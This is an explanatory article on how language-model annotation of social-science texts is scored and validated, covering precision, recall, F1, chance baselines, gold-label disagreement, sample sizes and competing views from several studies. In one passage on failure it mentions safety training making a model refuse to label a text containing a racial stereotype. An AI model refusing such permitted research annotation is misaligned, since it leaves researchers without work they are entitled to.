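# Uneven chatbot performance on similar social-science tasks, and the limits of aggregate scores

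## How a chatbot's work on a social-science task is scored

Social scientists use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for work that research assistants used to do. The models' performance varies a great deal between tasks, even ones that look alike. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) gave 19 models the same set of tasks in September 2026. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did fairly well at rating the politeness of requests between Wikipedia editors, scoring 66.9 out of 100, but scored 27.1 at rating empathy in replies on a peer-support site. Random guessing would score about 33 on either task, and none of the 19 models reached that on empathy.

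Researchers call this kind of labelling annotation. Each text gets a label or rating, and the labels become data to count. Ibrahim and Zaki point to audits of partisan content on TikTok and studies of political stance on Twitter that already rely on automated labels. Researchers also have chatbots answer surveys in place of human respondents, predict the results of experiments, and write and run data analyses. Annotation is the easiest of these tasks to score because every text comes with a label to compare the chatbot's answer against.

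### From codebook to labels

A construct is the concept a researcher wants to measure, such as empathy. A codebook turns the construct into written definitions and rules that an annotator can apply, and these are often much narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. One example is Ibrahim and Zaki's empathy task, which comes from a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with known labels) that Ziems, Held and colleagues assembled from existing social-science datasets in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2024). The original empathy codebook covers emotional reactions, interpretations of the other person's feelings, and "exploration", meaning attempts to learn more about that person's situation, but the benchmark keeps only exploration. A reply counts as strong exploration if it asks specific questions, weak if it asks general ones, and none if it asks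 neither.

In one example, somebody writes that they spent the day staring at a screen, too hurt to do anything. Another person replies that they wish they had the will even to play games, and that they daydream instead. The correct label for the reply is "no exploration" because the second person asks nothing, although many readers would hear fellow feeling in it.

To apply such a codebook with a chatbot, the researcher writes a prompt. Ziems and colleagues recommend giving the text first, then the question, then the possible labels as lettered options on separate lines, and finally an instruction to choose one even when uncertain. The model replies with a letter, which a short program converts into a label. This is called zero-shot use because the model gets instructions but no labelled examples or further training. The model does not always give a usable answer. On a task about implicit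 hate speech, Mistral Medium gave none for 368 of 498 texts in Ibrahim and Zaki's run. The researcher must then drop those texts or count them as errors, and either choice changes the score.

The researcher then compares the model's labels with gold labels, which usually come from people and are treated as correct. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) describes how researchers can do this on their own material, a procedure it calls validation. At least two subject experts label a sample of texts using the same codebook as the model. The researcher tries the model on part of the sample, looks at its mistakes and rewrites unclear instructions. The final score comes only from the rest of the sample, because the model will score higher on the texts used to tune the instructions than on new ones. Pangakis and colleagues suggest between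 250 and 1,250 texts, and considerably more when the researcher is looking for something very rare.

### Four counts, several scores

Suppose a researcher wants to find populist statements among 1,000 texts. According to the gold labels, 50 are populist. The model finds 20 of them and wrongly flags 30 others.

| | Gold label: populist | Gold label: not populist |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label: populist | 20 | 30 |
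| Model's label: not populist | 30 | 920 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that match the gold labels: (20 + 920) / 1,000, or 0.94.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are populist, 20 of 50, or 0.40. Recall is the share of populist texts that the model found, also 20 of 50, or 0.40. The two are equal here only because the model made as many false alarms as misses.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which again gives 0.40. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. For example, a model that flagged all 1,000 texts would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.05. Its F1 would be just under 0.10, while the ordinary average of the two figures would be 0.53.

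The figures so far are for the populist class. The same calculation for the non-populist class gives an F1 of about 0.97, because the model correctly labels 920 of the 950 non-populist texts, and 920 of the 950 texts it left unflagged are non-populist. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, here about 0.68, so every class counts equally, however few texts it contains.

The same set of labels can therefore score 0.94, 0.40 or 0.68, and a researcher could honestly report any of these figures. Which one matters depends on how the labels will be used. Somebody who wants to read the populist texts would find that most of the flagged texts are wrong and that more than half of the real cases are missing. But the labels would still give the correct figure for how common populism is, 5 percent, because the false alarms and misses are equal in number.

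The gap between 0.94 and 0.40 comes from the rarity of the populist class. With 950 easy negatives in the sample, a model can earn high accuracy while doing badly at finding the populist cases the researcher cares about. A program that answered "not populist" every time would have an accuracy of 0.95, higher than the model's 0.94. Real studies show the same pattern. Pangakis and colleagues had GPT-4, then a leading model, repeat 27 annotation tasks from published social science, all recast as yes-or-no questions. Its lowest accuracy on any task was 0.674, while its lowest F1 was 0.059.

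Precision also depends on the mix of texts. The model in the example flags 40 percent of populist texts and about 3 percent of the others. Given 500 texts of each kind, it would flag 200 correctly and about 16 wrongly. Its precision would rise from 0.40 to 0.93 and its accuracy would fall from 0.94 to 0.68, even though it classifies texts in the same way as before. The politeness and empathy test sets each contain 498 texts, with 166 per class, but a researcher's own corpus is rarely this balanced.

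Scores are also less reliable when the category is rare. If a chatbot finds 20 of 50 positive cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.28 to 0.54. If only 1 percent of texts were populist, a sample of 1,250 would contain about a dozen positive cases, too few to estimate recall precisely.

### What guessing would score

A score means little without the chance baseline, which is the score a model could get without reading the texts. This baseline depends on the measure as well as the task. The populism example appears again below, alongside two methods that ignore the texts.

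| Method | Accuracy | F1, populist class | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| "Not populist" every time | 0.95 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Flag 50 texts at random | about 0.91 | about 0.05 | about 0.50 |

Accuracy barely separates the model from the other two. Either version of F1 does.

Another remedy is to correct the score for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement between annotators, subtracts the agreement expected from guessing from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest possible improvement over guessing. In the example, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

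Baselines matter most when comparing tasks. Guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 50 on a balanced task with two labels, 33 with three and 14 with seven (benchmark papers usually multiply scores by 100). In Ibrahim and Zaki's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.7 at predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic, a task with two labels, and 63.2 at judging the political ideology of a sentence, a task with three. The scores are similar, but the model is about 12 points above chance on toxicity and about 30 above it on ideology.

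The empathy result needs similar care, because its macro-F1 of 27.1 is below chance even though the model's accuracy was 0.367, slightly above the one in three expected from guessing. When classes are equal in size and macro-F1 is well below accuracy, it is usually because the model heavily favours one label. A model that gives every text the same label has an accuracy of 0.333 and a macro-F1 of 16.7, which is what two small models scored on empathy in the tests by Ziems and colleagues. Ibrahim and Zaki documented this pattern in Jev, a commercial system that picks from a fixed list of labels instead of writing text. It recognised 92 percent of the replies with no exploration and 2 percent of those with strong exploration. "No better than chance" is a fair summary of the empathy scores, but the models were not answering at random.

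### How golden the gold labels are

All of these measures treat the gold label as the truth, which is reasonable for some tasks. One task in the benchmark is to tell from a Wikipedia editor's comments whether the editor is an administrator, and Wikipedia keeps a record of that. There is no such record for politeness, whose gold labels come from crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who judged each request by their own sense of workplace norms. Clinical psychologists supplied the empathy labels.

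Scholars disagree about how to define and measure many constructs, even before anyone labels data. Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (2026) cite the long-running debates over "populism" and "social class" in *BenCSSmark*, a paper that introduces a benchmark of French social-science datasets. Two competent teams may therefore write different codebooks for the same construct, and a model whose labels match one team's gold labels can fail to match the other's.

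Annotators disagree even when they use the same codebook. For a task on spotting misinformation from news headlines, Ziems and colleagues cite a kappa of only 0.51 between human annotators. Their best model agreed with the gold labels at 0.55. Since people agree with each other about as poorly, it would be odd to blame the model for its whole distance from perfect agreement. Some gold labels are also mistaken. Ziems and colleagues reviewed 50 texts from an emotion task where every model had missed the gold label, and judged at least 18 of those labels to be wrong. This was their own judgment, made after they saw where the models had failed, and it doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset. But it means some of the errors in a benchmark score come from wrong gold labels.

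Noisy labels probably don't explain the empathy result. Ziems and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large, an older and far smaller model, on labelled examples of each task. It scored 71.6 on empathy and 75.8 on politeness. It could not have learned anything from pure noise, so the empathy labels must follow some pattern, and zero-shot chatbots are failing to infer it from the instructions.

Researchers usually settle annotators' disagreements and publish one label per text, which hides how hard the text was to label. For the datasets they annotated themselves, Chatelain and colleagues keep two versions, one with a single settled label and one with every annotator's choice. Readers can then take low agreement as a sign that a text or a whole task is ambiguous. Agreement can't be measured for many social-science datasets, because a single expert labelled every text.

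### From one text to one number

A model's label for a text either matches the gold label or does not, and accuracy is the share of texts where it matches. F1 is calculated from the counts of matches and errors for a whole class, so an individual text has no F1 of its own. A task score is one model's result on one task by one measure, such as accuracy or F1. It may already be an average over several prompts. Ziems and colleagues ran each task with five wordings of the prompt and reported the mean, while Ibrahim and Zaki used one wording.

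An aggregate score then combines the task scores into a single figure. Ibrahim and Zaki excluded three pilot tasks from their 18 and took the median score on the other 15, which is the eighth score when all 15 are ranked. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median, 66.9, which is its score on politeness. Its empathy score of 27.1 is already below the median, so it could fall to zero without changing the aggregate.

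Another team could instead take the mean, measure each task from its own chance baseline, or give more weight to the tasks it cares about, and the ranking of models might change. The selection of tasks matters at least as much. According to Chatelain and colleagues, the best-known leaderboards include few social-science tasks, so a model's place on them mostly reflects its performance on other kinds of work.

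Researchers draw different working rules from scores like these. Pangakis and colleagues hold that anyone who annotates with a language model must check it against human labels on each new task, and that better models will not remove this need. Others think current models are now good enough on all tasks to serve as general measuring instruments, without a new check for each task. A third group accepts that performance differs between tasks but still considers a good aggregate score a fair guide to which model to use and how far to trust it.

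## The view that every task must be checked separately

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) reported an early and encouraging result on chatbots as annotators in *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*. They had ChatGPT label tweets and news articles for features such as topic and stance. It was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowdworkers and cost less than $0.003 per label. Other researchers who tried chatbots on other texts around the same time warned against using them.

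Pangakis and colleagues think that general verdicts of either kind are a mistake, because performance depends so heavily on the particular task and texts.

### GPT-4 on 27 published tasks

Most of the earlier studies covered only a handful of tasks. The broader ones, including the benchmark by Ziems and colleagues, used public datasets. If a language model was trained on much of the web, its training data may include those datasets and their labels. A high score could then come partly from memorization, in which case the model would do worse on a researcher's own unpublished material.

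Pangakis and colleagues therefore used 11 datasets that they obtained from password-protected archives or directly from other researchers. GPT-4's training data may still have contained some of the texts, which include tweets and Facebook posts. But it could not have contained the labels, as Pangakis and Wolken point out in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024), a follow-up on the same 27 tasks.

The tasks came from recent articles in leading journals. GPT-4 had to decide, for example, whether a record of a death in Syria described a targeted killing, or whether a sentence in a party manifesto was about the future. Pangakis and colleagues gave it the original codebook where they could get it, and otherwise a description of the concept from the article. It labelled over 200,000 texts (slightly over 75,000 according to the follow-up) for about $420.

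| Measure | Lowest task | Median | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.674 | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| Precision | 0.033 | 0.650 | 0.957 |
| Recall | 0.250 | 0.829 | 0.982 |
| F1 | 0.059 | 0.707 | 0.969 |

GPT-4's typical result was respectable. Precision and recall both exceeded 0.7 on eight tasks, but at least one of them was below 0.5 on nine others. On those nine, GPT-4 missed more than half of the real cases or was wrong about more than half of the texts it flagged, and on three of them it did both.

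Some of the spread in F1 comes from how rare the categories were, because rarity lowers precision. According to Pangakis and Wolken, the share of positive texts ranged from 0.04 to 70.7 percent. At 0.04 percent, a random sample of 1,000 texts would contain less than one positive case on average, so its F1 score would mean very little. Recall doesn't depend on the mix of texts in this way, but it still ranged from 0.25 to 0.98.

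The clearest evidence for checking each task separately comes from two tasks on the same texts. For a study of how American politicians have talked about immigration, research assistants labelled congressional speeches by whether they concerned immigration and whether their tone was favourable, hostile or neutral. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.811 on one of these labels and 0.259 on another. A researcher who checked only the first label would have had no reason to expect the low score on the second.

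Pangakis and Wolken also compared GPT-4 with an older method, which was to train BERT, a much smaller language model, on labelled examples. When BERT was trained on 250 examples, GPT-4 did better on 18 of the 27 tasks. Only 14 tasks had enough human labels to train BERT on 1,000 examples, and BERT did better on 10 of those. Both methods were scored against the same gold labels, so mistakes in those labels are unlikely to explain BERT's better results. If checking a chatbot requires a researcher to label a thousand texts by hand, the researcher could use those texts to train a classifier instead.

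Pangakis and colleagues based their argument on scores from GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. They meant the argument to hold for later models too.

### Two questions about news tweets

The 27 tasks differ in many ways at once. *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower comparison, using two yes-or-no questions about tweets from US news organisations.

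One question was whether a tweet was political, meaning that it mentioned something like a candidate, an election or a law. The other was whether it contained an "exemplar", communication researchers' term for a person who illustrates a news story. A tweet about two men rescued after 29 days at sea contains an exemplar, as does one that quotes somebody's opinion on an issue. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues chose these questions because most people share an understanding of "political", but few use "exemplar" in everyday speech.

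Three trained research assistants labelled 1,000 tweets for each question. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.86 for political content and 0.84 for exemplars. People with a codebook evidently found the two questions about equally clear.

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models, including Llama 3.1 and Google's FLAN-T5-XXL, on 200 tweets per question. They tried a generic prompt that only named the labels and a custom prompt that also defined them, each with and without a few labelled examples. They also trained classifiers on the human labels, and the best one used DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT.

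Most of the chatbots did well at identifying political content, where GPT-4 matched DistilBERT, but none came close to DistilBERT at identifying exemplars. Their precision on exemplars was uniformly low, and their recall varied widely. GPT-4 did worst with the generic prompt and no examples. It found only about one in ten of the exemplars, although 43 percent of the labelled tweets contained one. FLAN-T5-XXL also did very badly on exemplars, despite having been good at spotting political tweets.

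GPT-4's worst result is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because that prompt never explained what an exemplar was. Adding the definition generally helped on this task, but only slightly and not consistently. The comparison with DistilBERT is also uneven, since DistilBERT learned from hundreds of labelled tweets and the chatbots saw a few at most. The comparison is a fair guide for a researcher deciding how to use 1,000 existing labels, but it doesn't show how well a chatbot could do with better instructions, and it covers only one English dataset.

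Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues softened their verdict before publication. An earlier version of their paper had "Not Reliable" in its title, while the published title ends with "Sometimes". They still recommend that researchers label texts by hand and train a classifier, which goes further than Pangakis and colleagues, who accept the use of a chatbot that has passed the check.

### Inferring from one task to another

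Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* that language models' success is "non-transitive", meaning that a model that does well on one task may do badly on another that seems comparable. With a new statistical technique, one team works out its properties, and later researchers can cite that paper instead of proving everything again. With a language model, a strong reputation, a good benchmark score or a published success on a similar task is not enough reason to skip checking it on a new task. The two labels for the immigration speeches are an example.

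Argyle and colleagues are just as strict about failure. They hold that a single failure doesn't show that a model can't do a task, even though a single success is enough to show that it can. The task may be beyond all language models, or only beyond the one the researcher picked. Safety training may interfere, for instance by making the model refuse to label a text that contains a racial stereotype. Or the prompt may be poor. Researchers who mistake a bad prompt for a limit of the technology will give up too early, and those who make the opposite mistake will waste months rewording the prompt. By this standard, GPT-4's miss rate on exemplars is not evidence that chatbots in general cannot find them.

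Argyle and colleagues add that success on one task does not imply success on another, "at least for now". Pangakis and colleagues make the stronger claim that checking will remain necessary however good the models become. Their argument is brief but seems to rest on several premises.

The argument for checking every task separately starts from the fact that the quality of labels depends on the codebook and the text as well as the model. A vague codebook or a text with too little context can cause labeling errors. This is hard to dispute, since human annotators make mistakes for the same reasons.

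The argument also depends on the claim that a better model could not repair those faults. Halterman and Keith (2025) defend this claim in *What is a protest anyway?* by distinguishing mistakes in applying a definition from gaps in the definition itself. Suppose a codebook for protests doesn't say whether a strike counts, and the researcher meant to include strikes. Expert annotators can follow that codebook perfectly and still produce the wrong labels. A more accurate model would make fewer random mistakes, but it would not remove the bias caused by the missing rule.

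The view also assumes that a researcher cannot detect poor performance from the model's labels alone. This is largely true, because right and wrong labels look the same. Answers that change when the researcher repeats the question are a useful warning sign, but consistent answers can also be wrong.

Finally, the view assumes that results from other tasks cannot settle whether a model will do well on a new one, as Argyle and colleagues argue. This premise is the weakest because it depends on how models have behaved so far. If new models did well on every fresh task for several years, that record would be evidence about the next task. Researchers would still have to look for gaps in the codebook, but they might reasonably stop worrying about the model.

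Some evidence already supports this view. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, label texts from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the same texts with the same codebooks. All but one old, weak model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another. But agreement among the humans ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. That last figure is no better than chance, so even an excellent model has no stable standard to match on such a task.

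Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers should often suspect the codebook or the text before the model. They still advise researchers to hand-code a small random sample and to drop any model whose agreement with humans falls well below the agreement among humans. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, a 2026 case study of evaluative language, similarly recommends "case-by-case validation", even though the model it tested was more accurate than linguists in training and about level with a senior researcher. The recent dispute is therefore more about how to interpret a model's disagreement with human labels than about whether to consult those labels.

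### The check, step by step

The basic procedure comes from Pangakis and colleagues. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) later added several details in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*.

1. The researcher gives the same codebook to the human annotators and the model, because with different instructions a low score might only mean that the two were measuring different things.
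2. Before seeing any results, the researcher decides what score would be good enough for the planned use. Argyle and colleagues suggest registering this publicly. A short project can finish the check first and register the chosen model and prompt along with the results. A longer one can register the standard alone and pick the model later, since models may change in the meantime.
3. Subject experts label a sample of the researcher's own texts. Fang and colleagues recommend a sample that is reasonably balanced between categories, which gives more examples of the rare ones. The precision in such a sample will be too flattering, however, unless the researcher reweights it to match the real mix.
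4. The model labels a small part of the sample, and the researcher reads the disagreements. In one example from Fang and colleagues, a model rated how specific students' study goals were. On seven of ten conversations its rating was one point above the expert's, and its explanations suggested that it was also rewarding goals for being measurable. Agreement was 0.22 at first and eventually reached 0.89 after they revised the instructions. Gains of that size are not typical: most revisions by Pangakis and colleagues helped only modestly.
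5. If several prompts look promising, the researcher compares them on a second, larger part of the sample and keeps the best one unchanged.
6. The chosen prompt gets its final score on the remaining texts.

Fang and colleagues suggest using 10 to 20 percent of the labelled texts for exploring, 40 to 60 percent for comparing prompts and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. The separation matters even though the model isn't trained on these texts. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and the researcher tries each on 100 texts, some will score above 0.80 and some below by luck alone. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 0.86 on average. Real prompts tend to fail on the same texts, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the best prompt's score is still too high until the researcher measures it again on texts that weren't used to choose it.

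A poor final score doesn't always rule the model out. If recall is high and precision is low, people can review the texts that the model flags and ignore the rest. This approach suits GPT-4, which had higher recall than precision on 20 of the 27 tasks. Pangakis and colleagues also suggest splitting a difficult concept into simpler ones, such as labeling threats and slurs separately instead of using one label for hate speech. If nothing helps, they advise against using the model for that concept.

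### How many texts a check needs

The recommended range is 250 to 1,250 texts. Pangakis and Wolken used the maximum, with 250 for refining the prompt and 1,000 for the final score. Whether this is enough depends mostly on how many positive cases the sample contains.

If a sample of 500 texts contains 25 positives and a model finds 20 of them, its measured recall is 0.80. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.91, so the true recall could be mediocre or excellent. Accuracy can be estimated much more precisely because all 500 texts count towards it. A measured accuracy of 0.95 would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

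The three-way split increases the uncertainty. If 30 percent of the 500 texts are left for the final score, they will contain seven or eight positive cases. If a model found six out of eight, its true recall could be between about 0.41 and 0.93.

A standard formula gives the sample needed for a chosen margin of error. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) uses it to plan a check of accuracy:

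n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²

Here p is the expected score, E is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For recall, n is the number of positive cases, so the researcher must divide n by the share of positive texts to get the number of texts to label. With an expected recall of 0.80, the approximate totals are as follows.

| Share of positive texts | Texts to label for a margin of ±0.10 | Texts to label for a margin of ±0.05 |
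|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 490 |
| 25% | 250 | 980 |
| 5% | 1,230 | 4,920 |
| 1% | 6,150 | 24,590 |

The recommended range of sample sizes is ample for common categories. For a category that makes up 5 percent of the texts, the upper end of the range gives a rough estimate of recall, but for one that makes up 1 percent, it is far too small. Labelling extra texts from among those the model flagged would make precision easier to measure. It would help little with recall, because the missed cases are among the much larger number of texts the model didn't flag.

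### Whether checking cancels the savings

One objection is that people use chatbots to avoid labelling texts by hand, an advantage that may disappear if every new task needs its own human labels.

For a large corpus, checking the model against a hand-labelled sample costs much less than labelling everything by hand. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, reports that crowdworkers cost $416 for 5,000 comments, or about 8 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28. At the crowdworkers' rate, labelling the whole pool by hand would have cost about $2,160. Having two people label 1,250 comments and leaving the rest to the model would have cost about $236. Experts charge more than crowdworkers, but using them would also raise the cost of labelling the whole pool.

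The objection is sound for a small corpus. If a researcher has 2,000 texts, checking 1,250 of them means labelling most of the corpus by hand, and Fang and colleagues accept that hand labelling can be cheaper and more efficient for smaller projects. The objection is also serious when the category is very rare. Measuring recall to within 5 points for a category that makes up 1 percent of the TikTok pool would require labelling about half of the pool, even after adjusting the formula for the pool's limited size.

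The human labels can also be used to train a classifier, or the researcher can combine them with the model's labels when estimating the quantity of interest. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), combining 1,000 human labels with a model's labels gave estimates at least as precise as 1,250 human labels alone would have given. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels reduced the number of human labels needed by roughly another 6 to 12 percent on two datasets, and by zero to 6 percent on a third.

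These savings are small compared with the price difference between a crowdworker and a chatbot, because the 2024 method is meant to give valid results however bad the model's labels are. A researcher who accepts a good score on a held-out sample can save far more, but has to trust that the remaining errors won't distort the analysis.

Many published studies fall short of even the simple check. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used a prompted language model to measure a social concept. These papers included 50 measurement tasks and reported no validation for eight of them. One team had a model label headlines for four concepts but checked only the concept most central to its question. Argyle and colleagues warn against inferring from such a check that the model's other labels are accurate.

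In another case, Desai and colleagues found a comparison with human labels that covered only 50 of 68,000 posts. If 5 percent of the posts were positive, the sample would contain two or three positive cases. Cost is a weak excuse for checking so few, since even 1,250 posts would have been less than 2 percent of the corpus.

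## The view that current models are general measuring instruments

The opposite view is that current language models understand text well enough to work as general measuring instruments. A researcher would describe a concept in plain words, run the model over the whole corpus and treat its ratings as data, usually without a full check against human labels. The view grew out of two studies from spring 2023 that compared chatbots with human annotators.

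### Early wins over human annotators

Gilardi and colleagues used tweets and news articles that trained political science students had labeled for an earlier project on how social media platforms screen posts. They gave the students' codebooks to crowdworkers and to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and counted how often each matched the students' labels. The model's 25-point lead was over the crowdworkers. Because the students' labels were the standard, the study could not have shown a model doing better than the students.

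It also counted only the texts on which two students agreed, an average of 79 percent. This excluded roughly a fifth of the texts, presumably the hardest ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy still varied on the rest. When classifying whether tweets concerned content moderation, it was right 70 percent of the time for tweets from 2020 and 2021 but 59 percent for those from January 2023, because it misclassified tweets about the suspension of particular users.

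In *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, Törnberg (2023) chose a question with a known answer, so the model could score higher than the experts. He took 500 tweets that US senators had posted in the two months before the 2020 election, half of them by Republicans, and asked GPT-4 to guess each author's party. Two political scientists and ten crowdworkers per tweet did the same. GPT-4 was more accurate than every one of them and than the crowd's most common answer. One tweet praised "a friend, a neighbor, a mom" who might soon serve on the highest court. GPT-4 connected it to Amy Coney Barrett's nomination and answered Republican, as did seven of the ten crowdworkers.

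The two experts did not specialise in American politics, so specialists might have done better, but later work supported the result. In the published version, Törnberg's *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2024), language models also beat classifiers trained on labelled examples, the reverse of the result with exemplars in news tweets. *Large language models as a substitute for human experts* reports that GPT-4 matched expert coding of political texts up to 95 percent of the time and was less accurate on long news articles than on tweets.

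Despite these results, Törnberg himself wrote that "validation remains crucial" and that researchers should never assume the method will work on a new task.

### More than a thousand tasks

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) went much further in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, describing GPT as "accurate across domains and generally indistinguishable from human evaluators". Older text classifiers had to learn each task from examples, so success on one task was weak evidence of success on the next. Asirvatham and colleagues argue that a language model is a general reader, much like a research assistant, and that researchers can expect it to be similarly accurate on most labelling tasks.

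They estimate that rating 240 State of the Union addresses on ten attributes costs $3.46 with GPT-5 and about $2,600 with human readers.

The study has close ties to OpenAI, which sells all nine models used in the main test. Asirvatham works there, Mokski did the research while there, and the company supported the work. Shleifer is an economist at Harvard. The study also introduces GABRIEL, free software that puts the same question to an OpenAI model about every text in a corpus. OpenAI's *Scaling social science research* presents GABRIEL as a product of the company's Economic Research Team. These ties are a reason to read the detailed results in the appendix as well as the summary.

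To avoid picking favourable examples, Asirvatham and colleagues started from all of the roughly 317,000 text datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. About 3,000 were tagged as having labels made or curated by people, and about 2,200 of those had a permissive licence. A language model then screened out datasets that were incomplete, lacked gold labels, included images or audio, consisted of quiz questions, or had labels for something other than whole documents. That left 372, of which 338 could be downloaded and cleaned. GPT-5 identified the column that held the labels, and the pipeline generated a definition for each label from the context. This produced 1,141 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper article is about sport or whether a political speech is against immigration, with up to 200 texts each.

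| Model | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy | Middle half of tasks | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.647 | 0.635 | 0.525 to 0.780 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4o | 0.773 | 0.804 | 0.680 to 0.905 | 0.776 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.784 | 0.815 | 0.689 to 0.915 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5 | 0.812 | 0.850 | 0.714 to 0.945 | 0.824 |

GPT-5 did well on most tasks, but a quarter of them had an accuracy below 0.714, about ten points or more under the mean. For the leading models, accuracy on the task at the tenth percentile was "around or over 0.5". So roughly one task in ten, or more than a hundred in all, came out near or below what tossing a coin would score. (These shares give more weight to tasks with more texts.)

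GPT-5's median accuracy was 0.850, the same as the median Pangakis and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on their 27 tasks, though the tasks differed and GPT-5's median F1 was higher. The team that tested GPT-5 took such results as evidence of a general measuring instrument, while Pangakis and colleagues took them as a reason to check every task. They disagree largely about how much weight to give the tasks on which the models did poorly.

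### How "indistinguishable" was tested

The claim that GPT is indistinguishable from human evaluators comes from 23 variables that several people had rated separately. One was the formality of English sentences and another was the politeness of online requests. The other 21 came from Varieties of Democracy, a project in which experts rate countries' political institutions year by year. The claim doesn't come from the 1,141 tasks, because those have only one agreed label per text and so can't show how much one person would have differed from another.

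For each variable, Asirvatham and colleagues correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other people's ratings, then took the mean of those correlations. They also correlated GPT's ratings with the human average. If GPT's correlation was at least as high as the mean for people, GPT matched the consensus as well as a typical rater did.

| Variable | Typical human | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
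| Formality | 0.826 | 0.751 |
| Politeness | 0.446 | 0.523 |
| Democracy indicators, average of 21 | 0.570 | 0.714 |

GPT-5 was significantly better than the typical human on 13 variables, significantly worse on three and not significantly different on seven, which is a strong result for these variables. But correlation measures only whether ratings rise and fall together, so a model that rated every text 20 points too high could still have a perfect correlation.

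A bigger limitation is that the 21 democracy indicators involved no reading. The model received a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, and rated press freedom or judicial access from what it already knew. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, came close to GPT-5 on the 1,141 text tasks but was worse than the typical expert on all 21 indicators, with an average correlation of 0.379. The indicators seem to depend heavily on stored knowledge, which could include the project's published ratings as well as history. Only formality and politeness tested reading, and GPT-5 beat the typical human on one of the two.

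### Memorised labels and guesses from context

A model can give correct labels for the wrong reasons. The labels may have been in its training data, or it may infer one attribute from another, for example by labeling a speech pro-environment because it is left-wing. Asirvatham and colleagues call a measurement "direct" if it comes from the relevant content of the text.

To test whether models had memorised the labels, they compared results on datasets posted before and after each model's training data ended. GPT-5's mean accuracy was 0.814 on 716 earlier tasks and 0.806 on 425 later ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of 2.5. None of the models they could test this way showed a significant difference.

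The dates are the weak point, because a dataset may have been online elsewhere long before somebody posted it on Hugging Face. All 1,141 tasks have posting dates after September 2021, but researchers were sharing labelled texts well before then, so some of the "new" datasets are probably old. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge the problem but found few earlier copies when they checked a sample. The good results of GPT-5 nano are better evidence, because such a small model has little room to store thousands of obscure labels.

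Their main test of whether GPT guesses from context used 1,000 campaign speeches that GPT wrote in the voice of British Labour politicians, with nothing about the environment in them. GPT rated these speeches, then rated them again with pro-environment paragraphs added. The average pro-environment rating rose from 2 to 94 out of 100, while the left-wing rating barely changed. GPT was evidently not rating speeches as pro-environment just because they sounded like Labour.

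A test on real material gave a less clean result. GPT searched the web and compiled reports on local business regulation for American counties, and the researchers then removed the passages on the environment. Ratings for strict environmental regulation fell by 81 percent, compared with less than 10 percent for business taxes. Some environmental content remained in the reports, which largely explains why the environmental ratings did not fall further.

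Both tests are good evidence that GPT doesn't invent a position where the text contains none. They say less about ambiguous passages, where a human or a model would be most tempted to fill in the gap. GPT-4 did well on Törnberg's task precisely because it could infer a senator's party from faint hints. A model with that ability might read the same vague sentence about energy differently depending on who seems to be speaking. GABRIEL's standard prompt also forbids inferring one attribute from another, so a researcher with a plainer prompt could get a different result. (On accuracy in general, Asirvatham and colleagues found that prompt wording mattered little.)

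### When the gold labels are at fault

People who trust current models also argue that low scores may reflect errors in the human labels. If an annotator mislabels an item, a model that labels it correctly loses a point.

The effect is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no task. Suppose a share *e* of the gold labels is wrong, at random, and the model's true accuracy is *a*. The model gets credit when it and the gold label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

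measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

| True accuracy | Measured, 10% of labels wrong | Measured, 21% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
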